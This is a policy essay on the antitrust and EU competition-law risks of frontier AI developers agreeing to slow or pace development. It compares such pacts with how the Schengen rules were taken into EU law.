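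Competition law (antitrust law in the US) assumes that companies serve their customers best when they compete. If OpenAI and Google agree to delay their next models, they do what the law exists to stop, and the agreement may be illegal even if their intentions are good.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover many ordinary business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a company that decides on its own to delay a product does not violate it, even if its competitors then decide to do the same.

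Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, most famously price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that this category also covers agreements to limit output, including those that restrict the development or availability of products. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football on television, the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output outright because they are so likely to harm competition.

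The Court made an exception in that case. A sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things, so the Court weighed the effects of the broadcasting limits before finding them illegal. AI developers would struggle to use this exception, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

The federal government, state attorneys general and private parties harmed by a violation can all enforce the Sherman Act. A private plaintiff who wins receives three times the damages. If an agreement cost two million subscribers $50 each, the companies would owe $300 million instead of $100 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one company.

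### Why safety is a weak defence

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so a court could not accept the argument that competition itself was too dangerous for one profession.

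A developer that defends a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous makes much the same argument. Felstead thinks the claim that AI is different may have some merit, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't the developers' customers. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause if an outside test triggers it and somebody monitors it. But he doesn't expect a company's lawyers to rely on that leniency when being wrong could mean years of litigation.

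Developers have a better argument if they can describe safety as a benefit to competition. A hospital, for example, may refuse to buy any AI model until there is a test it trusts. A common test would bring in new customers and let developers compete for them, which a court can take into account under the rule of reason. This argument works for a testing standard but is much harder to make for a delay.

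Courts and regulators also have reasons to distrust claims about safety and public health. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on exhaust pollution to hold back emission-control technology, though the programme had looked like public-spirited cooperation. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

### Which terms carry the most risk

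Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several terms that developers could put into a safety pact, from sharing reports of near-misses to pausing development. The ranking below is an inference from general antitrust law, since no court seems to have ruled on any of these terms for AI.

| Term | Legal risk in the US | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
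| Sharing information about threats | Low | Discussing prices, product plans or release dates |
| Common testing standards | Low to moderate | Writing the test so that smaller competitors fail it |
| Joint audits | Moderate | Passing one company's results to another, or jointly punishing a company that fails |
| Shared conditions for releasing a model | High | Making one company wait because another's model failed |
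| A cap on the rate of progress | Highest | Monitoring and penalties, which help prove the agreement |

A warning that criminals have found a way to make models write malware helps every developer protect its customers and reveals nothing about future products. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that antitrust law should not prevent properly designed sharing of cyber threat information. The danger is that an engineer who starts by describing a flaw in an unreleased model may end up telling a competitor the model's release date.

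Testing together is also fairly safe legally. Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot. But a standard can keep competitors out. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to vote against a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against one of them in 1988. An AI safety test that only the largest companies can afford could similarly keep out smaller ones if customers come to insist on it.

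Whether an agreement on audits is lawful depends largely on what happens to the results. If Google and Anthropic hire the same auditor and each sees only its own report, they compete as before. If they agreed with Nvidia that it would sell no chips to a developer that refused an audit, they would be organising a boycott, which courts sometimes condemn outright.

For release conditions, Felstead uses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers are notified. They pause work on similar models until somebody has investigated the danger and reduced it, and resume once their models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

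- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But a failure at one company still keeps another company's product off the market.
- If the developers sign a formal agreement with each other to pause, a court could treat it as a plain limit on output and condemn it per se.

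A cap on progress goes further still, because it restricts every participant even when none of their models has failed a test.

Felstead points out that a pause would need features such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, which are also what a plaintiff needs to prove an illegal agreement. The Schengen states broke no law by inspecting one another's borders, but developers that inspected one another would be creating evidence against themselves. The White House accord is legally safer than a pacing agreement because it does not require a company to hold back a product when a competitor does.

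### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent a class of consumers, and ask for triple damages, an order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

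The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. Paying subscribers would then get less for their money, a harm that AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) also mentions. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. If a court treats the alleged agreement as illegal per se, sincere motives would be no defence.

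Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that every factual source in the complaint is an executive's public statement or a press article. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or insider confession, which antitrust plaintiffs often rely on. They allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay, which said developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety, as the offer. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had by then spent several weeks working together. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that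 going ahead without one shows intent.

Parts of this are persuasive. An agreement does not have to be secret or in writing to violate the Sherman Act, and executives can signal to each other through essays and social media as well as in private meetings. But the statements are ambiguous. Altman said he would not wait for permission to deal with safety, which is not a promise to release models more slowly. Lehane's remark could refer to sharing test results. Competitors who announce similar policies have not necessarily agreed on anything, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) a plaintiff needs facts that suggest an actual agreement to get past the first stage of a lawsuit. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged slowdown harmed them, which means comparing the models they got with better ones that nobody released.

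No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. Even if the companies win, the lawsuit gives them a reason to talk less openly about safety cooperation, because plaintiffs were using Amodei's public request for legal permission as evidence of guilt within a week of his making it.

### Do developers need a waiver?

Well before the lawsuit, in a 2024 submission to a US government agency, Anthropic called for guidance on what safety coordination antitrust law permits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination that would matter for pacing are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Altman's position is compatible with Amodei's, because Altman was speaking of safety work in general. Companies can test models, fix flaws and delay their own releases without a waiver, but they may need one to promise each other a slower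 pace.

Amodei's essay argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones, but an antitrust lawyer might read the phrase as a plan to keep the leading companies in the lead.

The Trump administration seems to see the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as an attempt to limit competition. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports a speech in which Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and that the exemption would let existing ones stop competing. He was giving his personal opinion and did not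 name Anthropic. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 also describes the exemption they sought as broad, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow one.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends largely on whom it covers. A challenger cannot catch up if every developer must slow down equally, but smaller companies can close the gap if the limit applies only to the most capable models. Ferguson's warning and Amodei's general plan leave open which form a real agreement would take.

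A July 2026 bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create a narrow exemption for AI developers that share threat information, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also, for a time, secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. Sharing threat information is already the form of cooperation with the least legal risk, so it is where developers least need an exemption, and an exemption limited to it would not cover an agreement on pace. It could still be useful if lawyers are stopping engineers from sending warnings that the law allows.

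Felstead wants clearer rules without a general exemption. Until 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened an inquiry into whether to issue new ones. Felstead would like new guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause by its effects instead of condemning it outright. In his 2025 paper, he also suggests that Congress could copy existing laws on shared research. One of these, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. If a venture has notified the government, a plaintiff can usually recover only actual damages instead of triple damages.

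Antitrust experts appear to be even less keen on an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of them whether developers that agree to slow down need special protection. Most who responded opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another argued that even guidance should not let officials trade competition for safety, because the Supreme Court had probably ruled that out in the engineers' case. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they would not act safely by themselves. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers without names or a count, so this is more a collection of arguments than a survey.

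Others think developers are exaggerating the legal problem. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing procedures offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They don't object to safety talks themselves, and propose a way to structure them until Washington has better leadership.

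The critics are right that developers can already do most safety work, but their argument is weaker for a binding agreement to slow down. Guidance would help less than many of the Chamber's experts hope, because it does not bind private plaintiffs. The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. The letter might influence a judge, but it would not have prevented the plaintiffs in *Buist* from suing.

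### When the government takes part

A government's approval does not make an agreement between competitors legal. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, and argued in court that federal officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this did not protect them, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. President Trump's signature on the White House accord therefore gives the six companies no immunity. If they used the accord's regular meetings to agree on release dates, they could be sued.

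Felstead writes that if Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a certain threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Each company would owe the duty to the government and would not need a promise from its competitors. The SAFE AI Act, the draft bill that would let a federal body limit how fast capabilities grow, would work this way. Companies that agreed among themselves to go slower than the law required would again risk violating antitrust law.

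Amodei now puts more weight on this route. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines possible legislation with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and a broader duty to pace development. Anthropic has meanwhile taken some steps on its own, which carry much less antitrust risk.

Developers may also campaign for such a law together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected companies that jointly petition the government, even when the law they want would hurt their competitors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can therefore ask Congress to impose the speed limit they might not be allowed to agree on privately.

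The Defense Production Act provides at least one compromise between a mandate and an ordinary private pact. Companies that make a voluntary agreement under the Act, with the government's approval and supervision, can use that agreement as a defence in an antitrust case. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress designed it mainly to help industry produce what the country needs in an emergency, so it may not fit an agreement to slow down. The administration would also have to be willing to approve and supervise the agreement.

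### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which succeeded the ban in the Treaty of Rome, prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It specifically mentions agreements that "limit or control" technical development, which is a fair description of pacing. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had agreed not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their cooperation on the technology itself. Developers that agree on a safety standard should therefore avoid promising that none of them will exceed it.

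Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 has a written exception. Competitors may restrict competition if this improves products or promotes technical progress and consumers get a fair share of the benefit, provided that the restriction is indispensable and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the Commission used the exception to approve an agreement between washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It counted the benefit to the environment as well as the savings on electricity bills. Developers could cite this decision to defend an agreement not to release models that fail a safety test. A general cap on progress would be harder to justify, since it would also hold back models that pass.

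An EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. Competitors normally qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25 per cent, so the largest AI developers may be too big to use the exemption together.

Article 101 applies to agreements that affect competition in the EU, wherever the companies have their headquarters. Even if Congress gave American developers an antitrust waiver, the Commission could still investigate their pact.

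## Who writes the rules when a pact comes before the law?

The Schengen Convention was a public treaty that the signatories' parliaments approved, but it left much of the detail to the ministers on the Executive Committee. In Statewatch's breakdown of Schengen decisions from 1990 to 1995, only three concern checks at internal borders, while 51 concern the SIS database, the national offices that exchange information about its entries, and its supervisory body.

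In August 1993 a group of Dutch legal experts examined the Committee's draft rules of procedure. According to FECL's *Schengen's "Executive Committee"* (1993), an article in a civil liberties newsletter, they found that meetings and deliberations would be secret unless the ministers decided otherwise. No international court could review the Committee's decisions, and the European Parliament had no power over it. The experts thought this especially serious because many of the decisions would apply directly to individuals, mainly foreigners and people facing criminal charges, who need a court's protection more than governments do.

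They also worried about the Central Group, the senior officials who prepared the ministers' meetings. Under the draft, these officials would choose which proposals reached the ministers. The ministers would receive the papers three weeks before a meeting. A minister who wanted time to consult parliament could ask for a delay of up to two months, but the officials would decide when the two months began.

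Two parliaments had tried to protect themselves, according to Statewatch's *Schengen*. A Dutch law of March 1993 required the government to submit draft decisions to parliament first, though silence for 15 days counted as approval. Italy set up a commission of ten senators and ten deputies that could delay the government's agreement. Because the Committee's decisions had to be unanimous, either parliament could in principle hold up a decision for every member.

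The Dutch safeguard soon led to a dispute. Statewatch's *Netherlands* reports that the government told parliament about the Committee's rules of procedure but did not ask for its approval, arguing that the rules did not "bind" the Netherlands. Most members of parliament disagreed. Piet Dankert, the state secretary responsible, said members would still see confidential papers on binding decisions and could debate them behind closed doors. In practice, he added, parliament would "soon leak the information anyway".

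### A treaty approved before its contents were settled

The governments signed the Treaty of Amsterdam in October 1997. That December a British minister told the House of Lords, in a written answer in Hansard, that the Schengen states had "now finalised a list" of the acquis, but they hadn't. By April 1998 the British government had given parliament the decisions it possessed from the period up to June 1997, except for six documents that the Schengen states classified wholly or partly as confidential. Other documents were incomplete or missing, and some were only in French or German (Hansard, 1998). In December 1998 Kate Hoey, the Home Office minister, told the House of Commons that the acquis would not be definitively defined until the treaty took effect, and that the Executive Committee would keep adding to it until then (Hansard, 1998).

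Britain was outside Schengen, so its government had fewer papers than the governments of the thirteen members. But the members' parliaments did not have a final text either. A report by the French Assemblée nationale reproduces an October 1998 draft that assigned legal bases to the Executive Committee's decisions. France finished ratifying the treaty in March 1999, almost two months before the Council adopted the final version of that text.

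The House of Lords committee that investigated the incorporation was "astonished" that most countries would finish ratifying before their parliaments had a definitive list in their own languages. It doubted that even the governments understood what they were taking over. At least seven Executive Committee decisions were wholly or partly confidential, and the Home Office had not received all of them. The immigration lawyers' association, ILPA, had such a short deadline that its *Enquiry into the Schengen Acquis* (1998) gave the committee only initial comments on the two draft decisions.

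When the Lords debated the committee's report in November 1998, Lord Bridges, a retired diplomat, said that governments should not sign treaties they do not fully understand. Lord Henley, a Conservative, gave an example recorded in Hansard. After the Amsterdam summit, Tony Blair had told parliament that if Britain wanted to join any of these areas, "no other country can block us going in". He was wrong about the existing Schengen rules, because any of the thirteen members could veto Britain's joining them. Henley blamed a Spanish amendment made in the early hours, and suspected that Blair and the foreign secretary had missed it.

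The European Parliament had even less influence than the national parliaments. In its evidence to the inquiry, Statewatch pointed out that the treaty gave the Parliament no part in incorporating the acquis. Statewatch also said that few governments, if any, had known what was in the acquis when they agreed to incorporate it. That seems too harsh on the governments whose ministers had adopted the decisions, but it fairly describes Britain's position.

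Some of the secrecy had a good reason. In April 1999 Hoey told the Lords that publishing the technical specifications of visa stickers would help forgers. But the Council also planned to give the Executive Committee's decision on confidentiality a legal basis in the EU treaties. In letters printed by the Select Committee on European Communities, the Lords committee asked what could justify this. Hoey replied that the Council already had the power to make rules on classified documents, and that the treaty's duty to publish legislation did not apply to the acquis.

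The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 20 May 1999* (1999) exempted from publication everything the Executive Committee had classified as confidential. The rest of the acquis filled 473 pages of the EU's Official Journal on 22 September 2000, almost seventeen months after it had become EU law. Some of the acquis was still secret in early November, when Agence Europe's *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 7836* (2000) reported that all of it was public. Later that month the Council declassified the first part of the border guards' manual and most of its annexes (Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 30 November 2000* (2000)). Until then, travellers could not read some of the instructions that officers applied to them. Parts of the manual for the offices that exchange SIS information stayed secret until October 2002.

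In the Lords debate, Lord Cockfield, who had been the European commissioner responsible for the single market in 1985, recalled serious doubts within the Commission about whether the Schengen Agreement was legal. He had preferred progress of doubtful legality to no progress "in a perfectly legal way". But he also cited the committee's report as an example of what happens when governments work outside the Community, and hoped they would never do it again.

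### What latecomers could join

In 2004 Britain asked to take part in adopting two new EU laws. One created Frontex, an agency that coordinates the guarding of external borders. The other required passports to contain a digital facial image and fingerprints. The Council refused, because both laws built on Schengen's rules for external border checks, which Britain had not joined. Britain took the Council to the Court of Justice.

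The dispute concerned two articles of the Schengen protocol. Article 4 let Britain ask to join existing rules, but all thirteen members had to agree. Article 5 covered new measures that built on those rules. Britain argued that the two articles were independent, so it could join any new measure just by giving notice. The Council replied that, on that reading, a country refused entry under Article 4 could get in through Article 5. The Council thought Article 5 was meant to reassure the thirteen that reluctant outsiders would not hold them up.

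Ireland and Slovakia supported Britain. Slovakia argued that the Council should have to prove that British participation would endanger Schengen, and saw no danger in this case. The Commission supported the Council and warned against a system of "pick and choose" that would leave a patchwork of obligations.

On 18 December 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain on both laws, in cases C-77/05 and C-137/05. According to the Court's press release, a measure that develops existing rules has to be consistent with them, so a country must accept those rules before it can help adopt the new measure.

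Britain also argued, as a fallback, that the passport law was merely "Schengen-related" and not an integral part of the system. In the *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 18 December 2007* (2007), the European Court of Justice found no basis for this distinction in EU law. But it held that the Council must have objective reasons, such as a law's aim and content, for classifying it as a Schengen measure, and that courts can review its choice. The Council therefore can't shut out a country just by labelling a proposal "Schengen". The passport law passed the test because verifying documents is the main part of a border check.

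Fletcher, in *Schengen, the European Court of Justice and Flexibility Under the Lisbon Treaty*, reads the judgments as clearly disapproving of Britain's selective approach. The Select Committee on European Union also had little sympathy over the government's defeat, observing that the government wanted the benefits of Schengen without weakening its own borders. Britain could still cooperate with Frontex on operations. The rulings are easy to defend, since Britain would otherwise have had a vote on border checks it did not carry out itself. But they also meant a latecomer had to accept the founders' rules in an area before it could influence later ones.

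Britain at least did not have to follow the rules it had no part in writing. Countries that joined the EU later had to accept them all. An AI company outside a developers' pact would be in a similar position if a legislature turned the pact into a statute.

### Cohere's objection to Amodei's plan

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, made this kind of complaint after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, he objected that a handful of powerful companies from one country would agree on standards and how fast AI should advance. He wrote that the rules for such a consequential technology could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

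Gomez has a commercial interest in this. Three months earlier, in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Gomez (2026) had warned that countries were "dangerously dependent on a handful of big tech companies", and Cohere offers itself as an alternative to them. He isn't against pacts in general, since Cohere signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments. Still, his description fits the White House accord. All six signatories are American, and they have agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord doesn't require them to include smaller or foreign developers in those meetings.

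Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that independent auditing remains "company-controlled" until the companies' measures are settled and public. Even an honest auditor may have to judge a developer by a standard that the developer helped to write and the public cannot read.

Government involvement does not necessarily make the rules public. The Trump administration appears not to have published the framework for the voluntary model reviews under its June 2026 executive order. If taking part teaches the largest developers what the reviewers look for, they will have an advantage over later competitors. As with the visa stickers, there are good reasons for some secrecy. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass, and some questions might help somebody build a weapon. But the government could publish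 the criteria for calling a model too dangerous, and say who applies them, without revealing the tests.

### Would strict rules favour the largest developers?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about the need to take AI's dangers seriously.

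The economic argument behind the charge is that a fixed cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for an audit, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 10 per cent. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety, because it would drive out competitors.

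The American state laws do not fit this argument well. California, New York and Illinois all reserve their main duties for large companies, so a start-up escapes most of the cost. (A revenue threshold may still discourage a company that is about to cross it.)

Developers that publish their model weights have more reason to worry. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor how people use it or withdraw it, so a law requiring either would in effect ban such releases. Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants such a ban. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 that praised the tradition of building on existing technology. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, which warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks and biological attacks but said the company had "never advocated for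 a ban on open-weights models". None of the three state laws contains such a ban.

There is better evidence that the industry has obtained rules that are easy for its largest companies to follow. After SB 1047 was vetoed in California and later bills there and in New York were cut back, the remaining rules largely required companies to have the kind of framework that the leading ones already had. This could also be capture, but of a kind that harms the public instead of smaller competitors. Politicians who feared driving AI companies out of their state might have made the same choices without any pressure, so the outcome alone does not show whether this was capture.

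### What developers know that regulators don't

Defenders of industry-led rules can reply that developers understand their models far better than any regulator. The accidents of 2026 support this argument, because the public learned about many of them from the companies' own reports. Companies also wrote safety frameworks before any legislature required one. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the White House accord a positive step in many ways because it charts a path towards self-regulation. He thinks it leaves other questions unanswered, though.

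But a legislature can use developers' knowledge without letting them write the text. For the EU's Code of Practice, independent experts wrote the drafts, and companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on them. The result is more demanding than SB 53. The developers' advantage in knowledge may also be smaller than it looks. Tabassi told the Associated Press that companies still need to invest in "scientifically valid" ways of testing their models, and that regulation will be weaker without such tests. If developers cannot measure a risk reliably, they are poorly placed to tell legislators how much of it is acceptable.

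Another reply is that rules make better law once somebody has tried them. Schengen partly supports this. Technical problems with the SIS emerged before the EU took over the database, and the Council could leave out many of the Executive Committee's decisions because they were no longer needed in EU law. Such experience shows whether people can follow a rule, but it is weaker evidence of whether the rule prevents harm. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had safety frameworks when their models got beyond their test environments in 2026. There might have been more accidents without the frameworks, but nobody has the evidence to show it. Illinois will require audits before developers have much experience with them.

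### Can a legislature repair the text later?

The last reply is that adopting an industry's rules does no lasting damage, because a legislature can amend them. Schengen is a good test of this, since it began with almost exactly what critics of developers' pacts fear. National parliaments could not change any Schengen rule in the Treaty of Amsterdam, so a parliament that objected to the secret decisions would have had to reject the whole treaty. The thirteen members' parliaments had at least approved the Convention years earlier, so what they accepted unseen was mainly the Executive Committee's work.

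In 2005 the European Parliament gained an equal say with the Council on most border rules, and it later defended that role in court. In 2010 the Council adopted rules for patrols at sea as a supplement to the Code, which let it avoid the full legislative procedure. Parliament sued, and in *Parliament v Council* (2012) the European Court of Justice annulled the rules because they contained political choices that only the legislature could make. The court let the rules stay in force until Parliament and the Council replaced them in 2014.

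Other inherited rules lasted much longer. The Executive Committee's 1998 decision on how members inspect one another remained in force until October 2013. Parliament had been unhappy with earlier attempts to replace it, and its civil liberties committee unanimously opposed one proposal on which Parliament had only a right to be consulted, according to Parltrack. In 2012 the governments chose a legal basis for the new inspection rules that again denied Parliament an equal vote. *Schengen controversy*, a statement by Parliament's Greens/EFA group, called this an "underhanded tactic" and listed other legislation that Parliament would block in protest. The Council adopted the rules anyway, after consulting Parliament.

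Schengen was also part of a larger backlog. Statewatch's *Secret trilogues and the democratic deficit* counts more than 700 policing and justice measures that the EU had adopted since 1976 with little or no democratic input.

EU law therefore corrected the secrecy and the lack of a court much more thoroughly than it changed the substance. Parliament and the Council rewrote many of the details, but they kept the founders' bargain of open internal borders in return for strict external ones, common visas and a shared police database. They may have agreed with it, but by the time Parliament had a vote, governments had also spent ten years building computer systems and training officers around the original design, so changing it would have been expensive.

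American state legislatures can act faster, because a majority can amend a statute without every government's agreement. New York changed its RAISE Act within three months of the governor's signature, although the changes made it weaker. California could amend SB 53 just as easily, but much of what matters is in the frameworks that developers write and change themselves. To take over that work, the state's legislators would have to set risk thresholds, which requires the technical knowledge they relied on the companies to supply.

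## Could a developers' pact follow the Schengen path?

The case for starting with a pact and leaving the law for later rests on five premises, all of which held reasonably well for Schengen:

1. A few parties can start without the rest.
2. Practice turns their broad aims into workable rules.
3. Outsiders gain by joining.
4. The parties can get the rules made law.
5. The law keeps the substance of the rules.

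A developers' pact would need all five. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about one in three.

### Can a few developers start alone?

France and West Germany lost nothing by opening their common border while Britain kept its passport checks.

Some safety measures work the same way. Testing and audits cost money, but a developer can usually pay for them and still release its models roughly on time. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit.

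A developer that slows down loses customers to those that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among the people building AI that a slowdown may be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). People with that much influence over their companies would have had less reason to ask the government for help if two or three developers could set a slower pace by themselves.

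The signatories disagree about who should design these tools. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer developers to design them voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and could do more harm than good.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed the calls for a slowdown. In The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026), Zuckerberg argues that every developer already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, because it would be liable for the harm they cause. His argument holds for damage a company can pay for, but not for a disaster that would cost many times what the company is worth.

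Three or four developers could therefore start a pact on testing, but a pact on the pace of development would need nearly every leading developer from the start.

### Does practice produce common rules?

The Schengen states took five years to turn the aims of their 1985 agreement into a detailed convention. They had to agree on the details because a border officer in Lisbon would decide who could enter Germany.

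Developers are under no such pressure. Each applies its own framework to its own models, so Google can work for years without finding out that OpenAI defines a "critical" risk differently. Since 2023 their frameworks have become similar enough in form for METR to describe their common elements and for California to require such a framework by law, but each company still sets its own thresholds.

This would change if several developers shared a laboratory to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, because they would have to tell the laboratory which results count as dangerous. The regular meetings under the White House accord could lead to such an arrangement, though the accord does not require it.

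### What would outsiders gain?

Under Kölliker's theory, a pact attracts reluctant outsiders when its members can deny them its benefits. A safety pact could offer several benefits, but its members control very few of them.

| Benefit | Who can withhold it from outsiders? | Who would find it attractive? |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Governments | Developers that sell to public agencies |
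| Cheaper insurance | Insurers | Developers that fear large claims |
| Protection from some lawsuits, or easier proof of compliance | Legislatures and regulators | Most developers in that jurisdiction |
| Shared data on threats | The members | Most developers, increasingly as more members contribute |
| Fewer disasters | Nobody | Everyone, but they need not join to benefit |

The Schengen states controlled both the borders and the police database, so they could decide for themselves which benefits to withhold from Britain. Developers would depend on governments for the strongest inducements to join a pact. The EU already offers one to companies that sign its Code of Practice, though it did not persuade Meta to sign.

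Threat data is the membership benefit most like Schengen's database, but withholding it from outsiders can harm members too. If members learn that criminals are using a trick to make models write malware and don't warn other developers, those developers' models remain open to the trick, and the malware can hit anyone. Members would probably share urgent warnings with everyone and keep only routine analysis to themselves, which would give outsiders less reason to join.

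Insurance has a different problem. Schimmelfennig, in *Overcoming Crisis in the European Union*, points out that voluntary risk-sharing among states drives away the states with the lowest risks. The same could happen to a pool in which developers insure one another. Suppose three companies expect yearly losses of $10 million, $20 million and $90 million, and split the total equally, paying $40 million each. The safest company pays four times its expected losses, so it leaves. The other two must now pay $55 million each, which is far more than the second expects to lose, so it leaves as well. An outside insurer that charges each company according to its risk avoids this, but then the most dangerous developer gets no discount for joining.

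Some outsiders also gain when a pact's members slow their releases. Suppose following the pact's rules would cost a developer $300 million a year, and membership would bring it benefits worth $350 million, leaving it $50 million better off inside. But an outsider can take $20 million worth of customers from each member that has slowed its releases. With two members, staying out is worth $40 million, so the developer still joins. With six, it is worth $120 million, and the developer stays out. This pact therefore becomes less attractive to join as membership grows, whereas Schengen's database became more attractive.

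Chinese developers are the most important outsiders of this kind. American government contracts and protection from American lawsuits mean little to them, and their government may not let them join. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that China cannot accept inspections that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. They also argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, concludes that no such agreement is viable without both countries.

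China also has its own plans for international cooperation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts groups such as the G7, whose members already share political values, with China's approach, which accepts weaker rules to build the widest possible coalition around access to AI and development. A country that dislikes a Western safety pact may therefore be able to join China's coalition instead.

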